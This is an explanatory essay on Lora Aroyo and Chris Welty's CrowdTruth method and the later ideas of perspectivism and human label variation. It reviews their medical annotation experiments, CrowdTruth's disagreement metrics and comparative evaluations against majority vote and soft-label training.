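# Lora Aroyo's influence on human label variation and perspectivist NLP

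## What Aroyo and Welty argued, 2013 to 2015

Lora Aroyo is a computer scientist known for arguing, with Chris Welty, that when people label the same text differently, their disagreement is informative and should be kept in the data. They began making this argument in 2013, when she worked at VU University Amsterdam and he worked at IBM, where he had helped lead the team that built Watson, a question-answering system. They based a method called CrowdTruth on it, which collects many labels for each item and uses the disagreement among them to score the items, the annotators and the labels.

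Two later strands of work in natural language processing (NLP) make claims related to Aroyo and Welty's. "Human label variation" is Barbara Plank's 2022 term for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as distinct from errors. Perspectivism is the view that people should preserve differing judgments when they build datasets, train models and evaluate results. Judging how much of this goes back to Aroyo, and how much others reached without her, first requires knowing what she and Welty claimed and what evidence they had.

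### Gold labels and agreement

A program that sorts text into categories usually learns from examples that people have already labeled. An annotator might record that a review is positive, a word is a noun, or a drug treats a disease. Developers fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest, counting how often its output matches the human answer. Both steps normally treat one answer per item, called the gold label, as correct. In most large collections, two or three experts label each item, and an adjudication step then reduces their answers to one (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021, *Learning from Disagreement*). Crowdsourcing is cheaper. Many people, mostly non-experts, label items online for small payments, and a method such as majority vote combines their answers into a single label.

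There is usually no independent record of the truth against which to check a gold label. Researchers therefore check whether annotators who work separately give the same answers. Raw percentages mislead here, because two people guessing at random between two equally common categories will agree half the time. In 1996 Jean Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged the field to adopt the kappa statistic, which content analysts already used and which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

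K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of cases on which the annotators agree, and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators agree on 70 of 100 utterances. Given how often each annotator uses each category, they would agree on 54 by chance, so kappa is (70 − 54)/(100 − 54), or about 0.35. Carletta passed on a rule of thumb from content analysis that a kappa above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions.

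Kappa quickly became the standard, and researchers made a habit of treating low agreement as a fault in the annotators or the task. Boguslav and Cohen describe a further assumption that human agreement sets the upper limit on what a machine can achieve. Artstein and Poesio warned against relying too heavily on high agreement, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Aroyo and Welty denied that low agreement shows that something has gone wrong.

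### The seven myths

Their test case was relation extraction in medical text. An annotator sees a sentence with two highlighted terms and picks the relation it expresses between them from a list that includes "treats", "causes" and "side effect". The list came from UMLS, a large American medical vocabulary. Aroyo and Welty (2013) recount in *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard* that an earlier version of the task, for experts, took eight months of setup before kappa passed .60 and needed ten pages of instructions for five relations. Experts argued vehemently for their own readings, and the rulings that settled these arguments sometimes satisfied nobody. Aroyo and Welty began to suspect that the demand for agreement was making the task artificial.

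Two years later Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, set out seven assumptions behind this way of working and called them myths:

1. One truth: every item has a single correct interpretation.
2. Disagreement is bad: good data have little of it.
3. Detailed guidelines help: if a kind of case keeps causing disagreement, add instructions.
4. One is enough: a single annotator per item will do.
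5. Experts are better: specialist texts need specialist annotators.
6. All examples are created equal: a match or a miss counts the same on every item.
7. Once done, forever valid: labels do not go out of date.

They argue against the first with a sentence in which gadolinium agents, given to patients with severe renal failure, "show signs of" nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators said that the sentence expresses a cause, others a side effect. UMLS defines a cause as strictly sufficient for its effect, and a side effect as a condition that may arise from a drug. But neither experts nor non-experts could tell which of the two a sentence expressed, and Aroyo and Welty conclude that the correct reading is a matter of opinion. The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. They grant that "cause" may simply include "side effect", in which case the annotators didn't disagree, and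 they suggest that the distinction exists in medical theory but is hard to express in ordinary sentences. These are problems with the list of labels, and one can accept them and still think that a better list would give the sentence one right answer.

The example for the second myth is stronger because it compares two sentences about the same pair of terms. Every annotator chose "treats" for "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus". The other sentence describes how DDT was used during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, to control the insects that spread typhus. For this one, annotators were split between "treats" and "prevents". A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since their shortage would not otherwise have mattered, but a quicker reader finds no clear statement about antibiotics and typhus. Annotators disagreed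 only on the sentence that required inference, so the spread of answers measured how clearly each sentence expressed the relation. A single gold label for each sentence would have hidden this difference, and a model would have learned from both as equally good examples.

Aroyo and Welty argue that long guidelines raise agreement by forcing annotators into choices they do not believe. The guidelines for ACE, an earlier relation extraction project, told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Under that rule, annotators had to place Monica Lewinsky in the capital when a sentence said she "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital", though on one clear reading she has left it. Aroyo and Welty call this perfuming the agreement scores. They also argue that some crisply defined relations are useless on real text. For example, they could find no instance in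 medical writing of the UMLS relation "manifestation" as defined.

These cases are telling, but none of this work directly compared annotators given long guidelines with annotators given short ones. The closest thing to such a test, in the 2013 report, instead showed that some guidance helped. Crowd workers at first read "diagnoses" in its everyday sense and missed the medical one. Once the team added a short definition and an example for each relation, the workers' answers came into line with the experts'. How much guidance is too much became a subject of dispute in the 2020s.

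The fourth myth is the one Aroyo and Welty tested directly in an experiment. They wrote that annotation projects usually give more than 90 percent of items to one annotator each and have several people label only the rest, to measure agreement. They had the same 30 sentences labelled by 10, 20 and 30 annotators per sentence. The distribution of labels looked the same with 20 as with 30, but different with 10. Across several such trials, 15 to 20 annotators produced the same relative distribution as any larger number up to 50. In the 30-sentence trial, annotators chose "other" most often, and the team concluded that its list of relations suited these sentences badly. One label per sentence would not have revealed this.

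But the chart of that trial pools the votes from all 30 sentences, so it shows the overall mix of labels stabilizing, which is easier to achieve than a stable mix for each sentence. Aroyo and Welty also said that the number of annotators needed probably depends on the domain and that they had not studied the question deeply. In a 2015 follow-up, *Achieving Expert-Level Annotation Quality with CrowdTruth*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty measured how much each sentence's result changed as annotators were added, and found that it became stable after 10. That is still several times as many annotators as most projects pay for, and the expense became a standing objection to the method.

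Aroyo and Welty gave the last two myths less attention. Their objection to the sixth follows from the typhus pair. If some sentences are clearer than others, a score that treats them alike loses information. For the seventh, they imagined annotators looking for terrorists in a sentence about Osama bin Laden's support for fighters against the Soviet army. They suggested that he would have counted as a hero in the 1990s and as a terrorist after 2001. They said they were only beginning to investigate this myth.

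### The crowd against the experts

Most of the figures concern the remaining myth, that experts are better. In the first round, the team gave the same sentences to two trained expert annotators and to a crowd of 30 people per sentence. The two experts agreed with each other on only 30 percent of the sentences. According to the 2015 article, the crowd's answers included 91 percent of the experts' labels, and its most popular answer matched the experts' label in 95 percent of the cases on which the experts agreed. In the 2013 report, the figures for what appear to be the same comparisons are 81 and 85 percent.

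The round was very small: Aroyo and Welty chart 20 sentences from it, and if those were all of them, 30 percent is six sentences. They also soon abandoned its list of labels. The list offered "treated by" and "may treat" alongside "treats", and much of the crowd's disagreement was between near-synonyms like these. Such a list would lower agreement between any two people. Most of the findings still held in a second round, for which the same experts labelled 70 sentences.

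The final round used 90 sentences from Wikipedia's medical articles, 15 crowd annotators per sentence and a tidier list of twelve relations plus "none" and "other". Two further experts decided whether each relation was a reasonable reading of each sentence. Annotations counted as accurate on a relation if they included it where it was reasonable and left it out where it was not. Averaged over the relations, the crowd scored .81 and the expert annotators .79.

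Despite the near-tie in average scores, the experts did better than the crowd on two other measures. They scored 1.00 against the crowd's .74 on whether the top choice was reasonable, and .98 against .73 on whether the choices were ranked correctly. Their lower average is due to a single relation, the very general "associated with", which they seldom ticked where the judges thought it applied. They scored .31 on it, and the crowd scored .87. Without it, the average over the other eleven relations is about .84 for the experts and .80 for the crowd. So the experts were better at finding the best reading, and the crowd was better at finding other acceptable ones, mostly of one loose kind. Aroyo and Welty care about those additional readings, so the crowd served their purpose well, but these results don't show that expertise adds nothing.

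Aroyo and Welty's one good argument for preferring lay readers is that experts read their knowledge into the text. One sentence mentioned the first physician to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy. The medical experts marked a causal relation because they knew that one exists, while the crowd marked none because the sentence does not state one. A program that has to learn from wording alone may learn better from the literal reading.

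Dumitrache and colleagues described the 90-sentence study as relatively small. Their follow-up used 902 sentences from medical abstracts, but scored only the "cause" relation. The experts were medical students who had just sat their licensing examination, and one student labelled each sentence. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the crowd's labels reached .907 at the best cut-off and the students' .844. A classifier scored .642 when trained on the crowd's labels, .638 when trained on the students', and .483 when trained on labels from one randomly chosen crowd annotator per sentence.

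The team took that last figure as evidence against the usual practice of using one annotator per item. But only one student annotated each sentence, too. The results suggest that one lay annotator is far from enough, although one medically trained annotator did nearly as well as a whole crowd. The crowd was cheaper, at two thirds of the students' total fee, and more readily available. Aroyo and Welty expected the approach to generalise across the interpretation of text, images and sound, but these experiments could not show this because they covered only English medical sentences and a single type of task.

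### The first CrowdTruth metrics

*Truth Is a Lie* presents the first version of the formulas for measuring disagreement, which changed in 2018. In the first version, each annotator's answer to a sentence becomes a row of zeros and ones, with one place for each relation and two more for "none" and "other". A 1 marks each option the annotator ticked, and annotators may tick several. Adding up the rows gives the sentence vector, which is the count of votes for each option.

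The central quantity is the sentence-relation score. It is the cosine of the angle between the sentence vector and a vector that points entirely at one relation, which comes down to the votes for that relation divided by the length of the sentence vector:

score(r) = v(r) / √(v(1)² + v(2)² + … + v(n)²)

A sentence's clarity is its highest score on any relation. The article prints the votes for 20 sentences. Sentence 735 has 13 votes, all for "symptom", so its clarity is 13/√169 = 1. Sentence 742 has 4 votes for "cause", 3 for "associated with" and 4 for "other". The length of its vector is √(16 + 9 + 16) = √41, so its clarity is 4/√41, or about 0.62.

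Aroyo and Welty treat the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation, not as a share of the votes. "Cause" got 4 of the 11 votes on sentence 742, or 36 percent, but scores 0.62, and the three scores on that sentence add up to about 1.7. The score therefore differs from what later work calls a soft label, the plain distribution of annotators' answers. In an example from *CrowdTruth Measures for Language Ambiguity* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2015), the relation "diagnosis" received 7 of 15 votes on a sentence about a test for tuberculosis and scored 0.84. Squaring the counts favours the leading answer and shrinks the effect of scattered minority votes, even though the method is meant to take minorities seriously.

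The scores then serve as weights, so clear sentences count for more in training and a model is penalized less for mistakes on unclear ones. This risks circularity, and Aroyo and Welty admit in the 2013 report that the approach "can be seen as self-promoting", because it widens the range of outputs that count as correct and so makes good results easier to get.

Relations also get scores. If annotators who see one relation in a sentence tend to also see another, the two are easy to confuse. If a relation does not score high on any sentence, people may not express it clearly in writing, and perhaps no model could learn it.

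A project that welcomes disagreement still has to catch annotators who click at random for the money. The method first sets aside the least clear sentences, so that annotators aren't penalized for being assigned them, and compares each annotator's answers with the rest of the crowd's. It then checks whether the annotator agrees with any other individuals. Someone who fails both tests counts as low quality. *Measuring Crowd Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2013), also by Aroyo and Welty, reports .98 accuracy in detecting such annotators. The second test protects a minority whose members think alike, but the method can't distinguish a lone annotator with an unusual, defensible way of reading from a careless one.

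### A modest claim and a strong one

These papers mix two theses that need different support. The more modest one is that, for "certain annotation tasks", disagreement reflects ambiguity in the items and provides useful information. It appears in the abstract of *Crowd Truth*, the version of the 2013 report that Aroyo and Welty published at the Web Science conference. The typhus sentences illustrate this thesis well, and the classifier that learned from weighted crowd labels gives it some practical support.

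By 2015, Aroyo and Welty were making a broader claim, basing their approach on the proposition that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. Dumitrache and colleagues called the discrete notion of truth obsolete the same year. None of the experiments provides evidence for or against these claims. A sentence can be vague without truth being relative. For example, people can disagree about whether a man is tall even though his height is the same for all of them.

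The experiments rely on some answers being wrong. The judges in the final round marked some readings as unreasonable, and the quality checks remove annotators who answer badly. By Aroyo and Welty's own account, the experts who saw a causal relation in the haemophilia sentence were mistaken about what it said. The work supports the view that an item may have several acceptable readings, some better than others, and that counting annotators' answers helps to find them. That is enough to justify the method, so someone who finds the relativism absurd can still use it.

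### Others with the same idea

Other researchers had made the modest claim earlier, and some made it separately at about the same time. In 2005 Massimo Poesio and Ron Artstein asked 18 students to mark what the pronouns and other referring phrases in one recorded dialogue pointed back to. One speaker tells another to send engine E2 with a boxcar to collect oranges, and adds that "while it's there it should pick up the tanker". Nine students marked the first "it" as ambiguous between the engine and the boxcar, six chose the engine and three chose the boxcar. Poesio and Artstein (2005), in *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, call it "misguided" to think that the right annotation scheme would remove all disagreement, and propose using disagreement to find expressions that really are ambiguous. They also noticed that disagreement between annotators can reveal an ambiguity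 even when each of them sees only one reading. Their paper made much of the modest claim eight years before the 2013 report, and neither that report nor the 2015 article cites it.

Barbara Plank, Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard, then in Copenhagen, studied disagreement over grammar. In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (2014), they had people label words by part of speech without guidelines for the hard cases. Annotators disagreed over the same kinds of words in newspapers, tweets and conversation. One hard case was whether "social" in "social media" is an adjective or part of a noun. Specialists who reviewed a sample of the conflicts judged only about a fifth to be errors, or less than 2 percent of all the labels. The team also showed ten of the hard cases to nine linguistics faculty members, who disagreed on eight. The paper recommends embracing such disagreement rather than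 writing ever more specific guidelines. This is close to Aroyo and Welty's case against their second and third myths, but the paper does not cite them.

Aroyo and Welty do cite a companion paper by Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, as using a similar idea. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard had pairs of annotators label 500 tweets and measured how often the annotators confused each pair of tags. They then trained a program that received a smaller correction for confusing tags that people also confuse. Accuracy rose slightly on new data, from .838 to .843 on one test set. The design is more conservative than CrowdTruth because each word keeps its single gold label, and disagreement only changes the size of the correction for a mistake. This paper does not cite Aroyo and Welty either. In a 2021 survey of the field, however, Uma and colleagues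 credited the slogan "disagreement is signal, not noise" to Aroyo and Welty.

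## How CrowdTruth performed when others tested it, 2018 to 2021

When three people disagree with everyone else about a sentence, the sentence may be unclear or the three may be careless. Scoring the sentence requires knowing which annotators to trust, which in turn depends on knowing which sentences are unclear. The first CrowdTruth metrics avoided this circularity by setting aside the least clear sentences before scoring annotators. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018), which Aroyo and Welty co-authored, replaced that step with formulas that compute the quality of items, annotators and labels from one another.

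### Scores that depend on one another

Every quality score lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 1. A program repeatedly recalculates all the scores, using the previous results in the formulas, until the scores hardly change.

The basic ingredient is the agreement between two annotators on an item, which is the cosine between their rows of zeros and ones. It is 1 if they made the same choices and 0 if their choices have nothing in common. The quality of an item is the average agreement over all pairs of annotators who labelled it, with more weight on pairs of good annotators:

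item quality = Σ agreement(i, j) × W(i) × W(j) / Σ W(i) × W(j)

W(i) is the quality of annotator i, which is the product of two averages:

W(i) = (agreement with each other annotator) × (agreement with the combined answers of all the others)

Both averages give more weight to clear items, so disagreeing on a sentence that confuses everyone lowers an annotator's score only a little. For tasks with a fixed list of labels, and only for those, the program also scores the quality of each label, which is the chance that when one annotator picks it for an item, another does too. Confusing labels then count for less when the program measures agreement.

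Once the numbers settle, the method calculates how clearly an item expresses a label:

score(label) = Σ W(i) over annotators who chose it / Σ W(i) over all annotators of the item

If all annotators are equally good, the 2018 score is the share of people who chose the label. It therefore drops the squaring that favoured the leading answer in the first version, but its weights can now reduce the influence of minority votes.

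### What happens to a consistent minority

An invented example, not from the paper but using its formulas, shows how extreme this can be. Suppose 15 annotators label each item in a set A or B. On every item, the same 3 choose B and the other 12 choose A.

In the first pass, all weights are 1. An annotator in the majority agrees with 11 of the 14 others, an average of 0.79. Those 14 cast 11 votes for A and 3 for B, so the second average is 11/√(11² + 3²), or 0.96. The product of the two averages is about 0.76. An annotator in the minority agrees with 2 of the 14 others, or 0.14, and the second average is 2/√(12² + 2²), or 0.16, so the product is about 0.02.

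B had 20 percent of the votes, but the new weights reduce its share to (3 × 0.0235)/(3 × 0.0235 + 12 × 0.758), which is less than 1 percent. In the next pass the quality of each item rises from 0.66 to 0.98, as if the annotators had been almost unanimous, even though the method was meant to preserve disagreement.

This happens because the minority dissents consistently. If the same three people dissented on only one item in ten, their weights would stay above 0.8, and B would keep about 18 percent on the disputed item. The formulas therefore reduce the weights of people who apply a different standard throughout much more than those of people who dissent occasionally.

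Dumitrache and colleagues had a good reason for the harshness, because they wanted to stop careless work from making clear data look ambiguous. Three people who click the second button every time would produce the same data as in the example, and no one could tell them apart from three people with a sincere, shared view from the votes alone. The paper suggests that agreement between pairs of annotators can help find "communities of thought", and anyone who inspected the pairs would see that the three always agree with each other. The annotator score hides this because it averages their agreement with one another and their disagreement with everyone else.

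### The authors' comparison with majority vote

The main evidence that CrowdTruth produces better labels comes from its own developers. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues compared it with majority vote on four tasks. They used an extended form of the older cosine score, not the formulas above, so the comparison doesn't test the 2018 weights.

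In two of the tasks, annotators chose from fixed lists of labels to identify "cause" and "treat" relations in medical sentences or to match tweets to eight news events. In the two open-ended tasks, they highlighted the words that describe events in a news sentence or typed keywords for a short sound recording.

The measure was again F1, calculated from precision (P), the share of a method's labels that are right, and recall (R), the share of the right labels that it finds:

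F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Task | Items | Annotators per item | CrowdTruth F1 | Majority vote F1 | Expert F1 | Single annotator F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 975 | 15 | .908 | .847 | .895 | .346 |
| Events in tweets | 3,019 | 7 | .955 | .932 | no experts | .884 |
| Events in news | 200 | 15 | .956 | .544 | .963 | .554 |
| Sounds | 284 | 10 | .843 | .258 | .450 | .178 |

CrowdTruth beat majority vote on all four tasks. The margin was small when annotators chose from a fixed list of answers and large otherwise. On the medical and news tasks, CrowdTruth did not differ from the experts by a statistically significant amount. The results also supported Aroyo and Welty's view that projects use too few annotators. F1 levelled off at about 8 annotators for the medical sentences, 5 for tweets and 10 for news, and was still rising at 10 for sounds.

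The large gaps are due more to majority vote than to CrowdTruth. One annotator described a sound as a balloon popping and another as a gunshot, and both tags are reasonable. It is rare for half of the annotators to type the same word, so majority vote keeps only the most popular tags and misses most of the acceptable ones. Its recall on sounds was .148. Every method had a precision of 1 on that task, because the team accepted every tag from annotators who had passed its quality checks. Accepting more tags could therefore only improve a method's score.

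CrowdTruth also had an advantage in the choice of cut-off, the score above which a label counts as present. The team tried a range of cut-offs and reported the best for each task, from .6 for medical relations down to .05 for news, while majority vote kept its usual cut-off of one half. The *Semantic Web Journal*, which printed Dumitrache and colleagues' study in 2021, publishes its peer reviews, and several reviewers objected to the set-up. Gerhard Wohlgenannt, who reviewed the manuscript in 2017, expected that accepting any label with, say, 30 percent of the votes would do about as well, but the published comparison doesn't include that test. An anonymous reviewer called majority vote a weak baseline and asked for stronger ones.

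The right answers were also disputed. Where the crowd and the experts disagreed, one of the authors decided who was right. In one medical sentence, a syndrome is "characterized by distinctive skin lesions". The expert saw no causal relation, but the crowd's score for "cause" was .98, and the author sided with the crowd. Either answer is defensible. In 2018 a reviewer of the revised manuscript asked Dumitrache and colleagues for a comparison that used only the experts' labels. They added it, and CrowdTruth kept its lead on the open-ended tasks, but majority vote did essentially as well on the medical one. Dumitrache and colleagues replied that the expert labels contain errors and omissions.

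Before any of this, the team had removed annotators it classed as spammers. It says it aimed to catch people "in constant disagreement", not to punish dissent from the majority. Its rule of thumb was to mark annotators whose agreement scores fell outside the task's standard deviation. The three people who always chose B in the example above would be two standard deviations below the average, so this filter would also have flagged them. Wohlgenannt asked for evidence that the filter caught the right people. The article reports that the team checked samples by hand, but gives no results.

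### The survey of 2021

Uma and colleagues supplied the stronger competing methods. CrowdTruth had a direct, documented influence on their survey, which adopted the slogan that disagreement is signal, reused the medical sentences and CrowdTruth's labels for them, and tested a scoring measure from the project. The survey's authors included Plank, Hovy and Poesio, and some of the competing methods were theirs.

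They trained models on six datasets. Four are about language: parts of speech in tweets, whether a phrase refers to something new or already mentioned, the medical relation "cause", and entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another. The other two contain photographs, with scenes in LabelMe and small, blurry images of objects in CIFAR-10H. For each dataset they trained the same model many times, changing only how it learned from the human labels.

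One alternative to CrowdTruth was a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes each item has one true label, estimates how often each annotator mistakes one label for another, and works out which label is most probably true. Another was soft-label training, in which a model learns to reproduce the distribution of annotators' answers. The survey also included models trained on gold labels for comparison.

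The medical data consisted of 975 sentences with at least 15 annotators each, and the question was whether a sentence expressed "cause". The gold label was a single medical expert's yes or no. CrowdTruth's labels matched it on 80.5 percent of sentences, against 74.6 percent for majority vote and 76 percent for Dawid and Skene's method. But CrowdTruth's score for "cause" used the votes for all 14 options on the original list, whereas the other methods used only whether each annotator had ticked "cause". CrowdTruth's developers had also chosen the cut-off by trying several.

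### Hard and soft evaluation

The survey scored every model in two ways. Hard evaluation compares the model's answer with the gold label, using measures such as accuracy and F1. Soft evaluation compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels with the distribution of annotators' answers. The main soft measure was cross-entropy. For one item it is

cross-entropy = −Σ p(c) × log q(c)

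where p(c) is the share of annotators who chose label c and q(c) is the model's probability for it. Suppose that 12 of 15 annotators say yes. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.50, and one that gives it 0.99 has 0.93. Both models answer yes, so hard evaluation can't distinguish them, but soft evaluation penalises the second for treating a contested item as settled.

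The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, followed by cross-entropy. Higher F1 and lower cross-entropy are better.

| Dataset | Gold labels | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | CrowdTruth | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical "cause" | 84.5 / 0.57 | 65.2 / 0.52 | 67.8 / 0.35 | 76.1 / 0.61 | 66.4 / 0.31 |
| Parts of speech | 89.0 / 3.35 | 76.9 / 2.58 | 76.6 / 2.52 | 78.1 / 1.48 | 78.8 / 1.36 |
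| New or old mention | none for training | 90.6 / 0.40 | 92.8 / 0.30 | 91.1 / 0.40 | 92.8 / 0.27 |
| Entailment | 61.3 / 0.77 | 60.6 / 0.79 | 60.3 / 0.77 | 59.5 / 0.67 | 60.7 / 0.74 |
| LabelMe scenes | 97.2 / 5.16 | 79.5 / 3.07 | 83.0 / 2.90 | 84.0 / 2.72 | 84.0 / 1.64 |
| CIFAR-10H objects | 65.5 / 2.61 | 65.1 / 2.63 | 65.5 / 2.55 | 63.9 / 1.76 | 66.4 / 1.11 |

On the medical data, CrowdTruth had by far the best F1 of any method that used only the crowd's answers, but its accuracy was 75.2, the same as majority vote. Both results are possible because about three quarters of the gold labels are "no". A program that answered "no" to every sentence would have an accuracy of about 75 and an F1 of about 64 on the survey's version, which weights each answer's F1 by how frequent the answer is. The model trained on majority votes scored hardly better, so it was probably finding very few of the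 sentences that express a cause. The CrowdTruth model made as many mistakes but found more of these sentences. This fits Uma and colleagues' explanation that CrowdTruth aims to find good examples of the relation.

CrowdTruth did poorly at training a model to imitate the crowd's uncertainty. Its cross-entropy of 0.610 was about twice that of soft-label training and worse than that of gold labels. This must be partly because a cut-off had turned its graded scores into yes-or-no labels before training, which discarded the information the project set out to keep. When the survey used the scores as weights in training, as Aroyo and Welty had proposed, accuracy and F1 fell slightly. On a different soft measure, which checks whether a model is uncertain about the same items as people are, CrowdTruth did better than gold labels, majority vote or Dawid and Skene's method, but not as well as soft-label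 training.

For the other five datasets, the survey trained models directly on CrowdTruth's cosine scores instead of applying a cut-off. CrowdTruth beat majority vote on F1 in three of them and lost in two, and it was not the best method in any. Its cross-entropy was lower than majority vote's on four of the five, which suggests that the scores carry useful information about disagreement. But ordinary soft labels, which need no special formula, did even better on four of the five.

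Switching from hard to soft evaluation largely reversed the ranking of methods, a pattern that matters well beyond CrowdTruth. On LabelMe, gold labels gave the best F1 and the worst cross-entropy of the methods compared. Models tend to do best on the kind of evaluation that resembles their training, and Uma and colleagues admit that this may be their least surprising result. It was still worth establishing, because much earlier work that questioned gold labels had gone on using them to measure success. The exception under hard evaluation was CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 careful annotators per image. There, training on soft labels beat training on gold labels even when the gold labels were the test. Their survey recommends reporting a soft measure alongside a hard one wherever disagreement is more than slight, and they see no reason for now to prefer anything more elaborate than cross-entropy.

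The survey also tried a version of F1 from the CrowdTruth project that gives less weight to items on which annotators disagree. It ranked the methods much as ordinary F1 did, but every score rose, and the gap between models trained with gold labels and those trained on crowd labels alone narrowed. For part-of-speech tagging, the gap between the best model of each kind fell from 11.1 points to 5.8. Aroyo and Welty had conceded in 2013 that their approach could look self-promoting because it raises scores. To consider the higher scores fairer, one must already accept that mistakes on contested items matter less.

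The hard results for the medical data have a similar problem because they treat one expert's answer as the truth, an assumption CrowdTruth disputes. A model loses points whenever its answer matches a sensible crowd's instead of a mistaken expert's, and a model trained on experts' labels can gain points by reproducing their habits. Soft evaluation avoids this, but it scores models on how closely they match the crowd's labels, including any careless ones. Individual annotators' agreement with the gold label on the medical task ranged from 0% to 100%, so some of the variation that models are rewarded for matching may be carelessness, which CrowdTruth tries to remove.

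None of these experiments used the 2018 formulas, so they don't show how often real minorities lose their votes as the invented one does. The models are also old. For the medical sentences, the survey further trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on fewer than a thousand examples. Today's language models learn far more before they are trained on any such labels, so the size of the gaps, or even the order of the methods, could be different.

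## Perspectivism and human label variation, 2021 to 2022

CrowdTruth's 2018 formulas can give almost no weight to the votes of a consistent minority. A group of researchers in Turin and Milan saw such minorities as a main reason to preserve disagreement. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping annotators' differing views when building datasets, an approach they called "data perspectivism". Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) published a revised version under the same title. Between the two versions, Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation". Plank and the perspectivists both cite Aroyo and Welty, but the perspectivists took much more from them.

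### Weak and strong perspectivism

Cabitza and colleagues build their opening argument around two "fallacies" that they credit Aroyo and Welty with identifying: that every item has only one correct interpretation, and that disagreement is bad. These are the first two of the seven myths. They later credit Aroyo and Welty with the whole list, and they cite the 2015 article again when they advise projects to let annotators say that none of the available labels fits.

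They then divide perspectivism into two versions. Under the weak version, a project collects judgments from several people and reduces them to one label per item by majority vote, weighted vote, or a discussion in which experts agree on an answer. Under the strong version, the project keeps all the labels when it trains or tests a model. The simplest way is to include one copy of each item for every label it received. If 12 annotators say yes and 3 say no, the dataset contains 12 copies labeled yes and 3 labeled no.

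Weak perspectivism is broad enough to include much of what Aroyo and Welty attacked. Using two or three experts followed by an adjudicator would qualify, as long as everyone had a say. CrowdTruth is weak perspectivism when a cut-off turns its scores into yes-or-no labels, and closer to strong perspectivism when the scores are used as weights in training.

Basile and colleagues suggest choosing between the versions according to where a task falls on a spectrum from objective to subjective, though no real task is at either extreme. They warn that medicine is less objective than it looks, citing a kappa of only 0.25 for agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides. But low agreement doesn't always favour the strong version. When a task requires rare skill, they suggest weighting the annotators to find the most reliable ones, which assumes that some are right and others wrong.

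Cabitza and colleagues also argue that majority labels may represent hardly anyone. In one study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of them. This is weak evidence, since 89 percent is fairly high and a diagnosis is meant to be right about the patient, not to represent the doctors. Their example of emotion judgments is better, because people matched the majority less than half the time on average and it is less clear that anyone else knows the right answer.

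### From unclear items to people who differ

Aroyo and Welty used disagreement mostly to learn about the items being annotated. Annotators split over the DDT sentence because it was harder to read than the one about antibiotics, and a different group would probably have split over it too. Perspectivists are more interested in who disagrees. Cabitza and colleagues want to give people with minority views a voice and to avoid presenting the majority's opinion as objective advice. They ask whose opinion a model relies on when it makes a prediction.

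Basile, Fell and colleagues, including Plank, Poesio and Uma, raise both concerns in their position paper *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021). They trace disagreement to differences between people, to properties of the item, and to context, since the same person may answer differently on another day. They cite Aroyo and Welty, along with two other works, for the idea that disagreement is informative.

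Hate speech is their main example of differences between people. Sohail Akhtar, Basile and Viviana Patti had devised a polarisation index, which is high when annotators agree within their group but not with the other group. They used it to derive a separate set of gold labels for each group and trained a model on each set. Under CrowdTruth's formulas, the smaller group would score as poor annotators, whereas this index measures the division between the groups. Basile had gone further in 2020 and proposed training a model for each annotator, testing it against that annotator's labels and averaging the scores. He tried this only on simulated annotators, so the experiment could not show whether real people are consistent enough for it to work.

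The perspectivists give two conflicting reasons for distrusting majorities. Most annotators may be wrong about a complex case, with the real experts in the minority, or several views may be legitimate. A project should adopt the minority's answer in the first case but keep both answers in the second. Researchers can't tell from votes alone which case they are dealing with. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and add that researchers still need to work out when the separation is possible at all.

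### Plank's "human label variation"

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) defines human label variation as plausible variation in annotation. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that competing views cannot all be right. If one person labels a photograph "street" and another labels it "tall building", both may be right.

Her main complaint is that researchers deal with variation piecemeal, although it affects data, modelling and evaluation. For data, she asks projects to release every annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset, along with background information about the annotators and a record of how they worked.

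She divides modelling methods into those that resolve variation and those that embrace it. Developers resolve it by combining labels into one or discarding items with low agreement. They embrace it by training on all the labels, or by adding information about variation to a gold label, as her own part-of-speech tagger did in 2014. CrowdTruth is hard to place in this division. Uma and colleagues class it as an aggregation method, along with Dawid and Skene's, which would put it among the methods that resolve variation.

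Plank objects that most papers introducing ways to learn from variation still evaluate them against gold labels. She recommends adding soft measures, but leaves open which measure suits which task.

Aroyo and Welty have a small place in this work. Plank cites their 2015 article as one of four works showing that people often differ for good reasons. She cites it again in a long list of earlier terms, where she associates CrowdTruth with "a range of reasonable interpretations". The same list includes Poesio and Artstein's work on ambiguous pronouns, "hard cases" in linguistics and "human uncertainty" in computer vision. Plank had made a similar argument in 2014, so these citations do not show that she got the idea from CrowdTruth.

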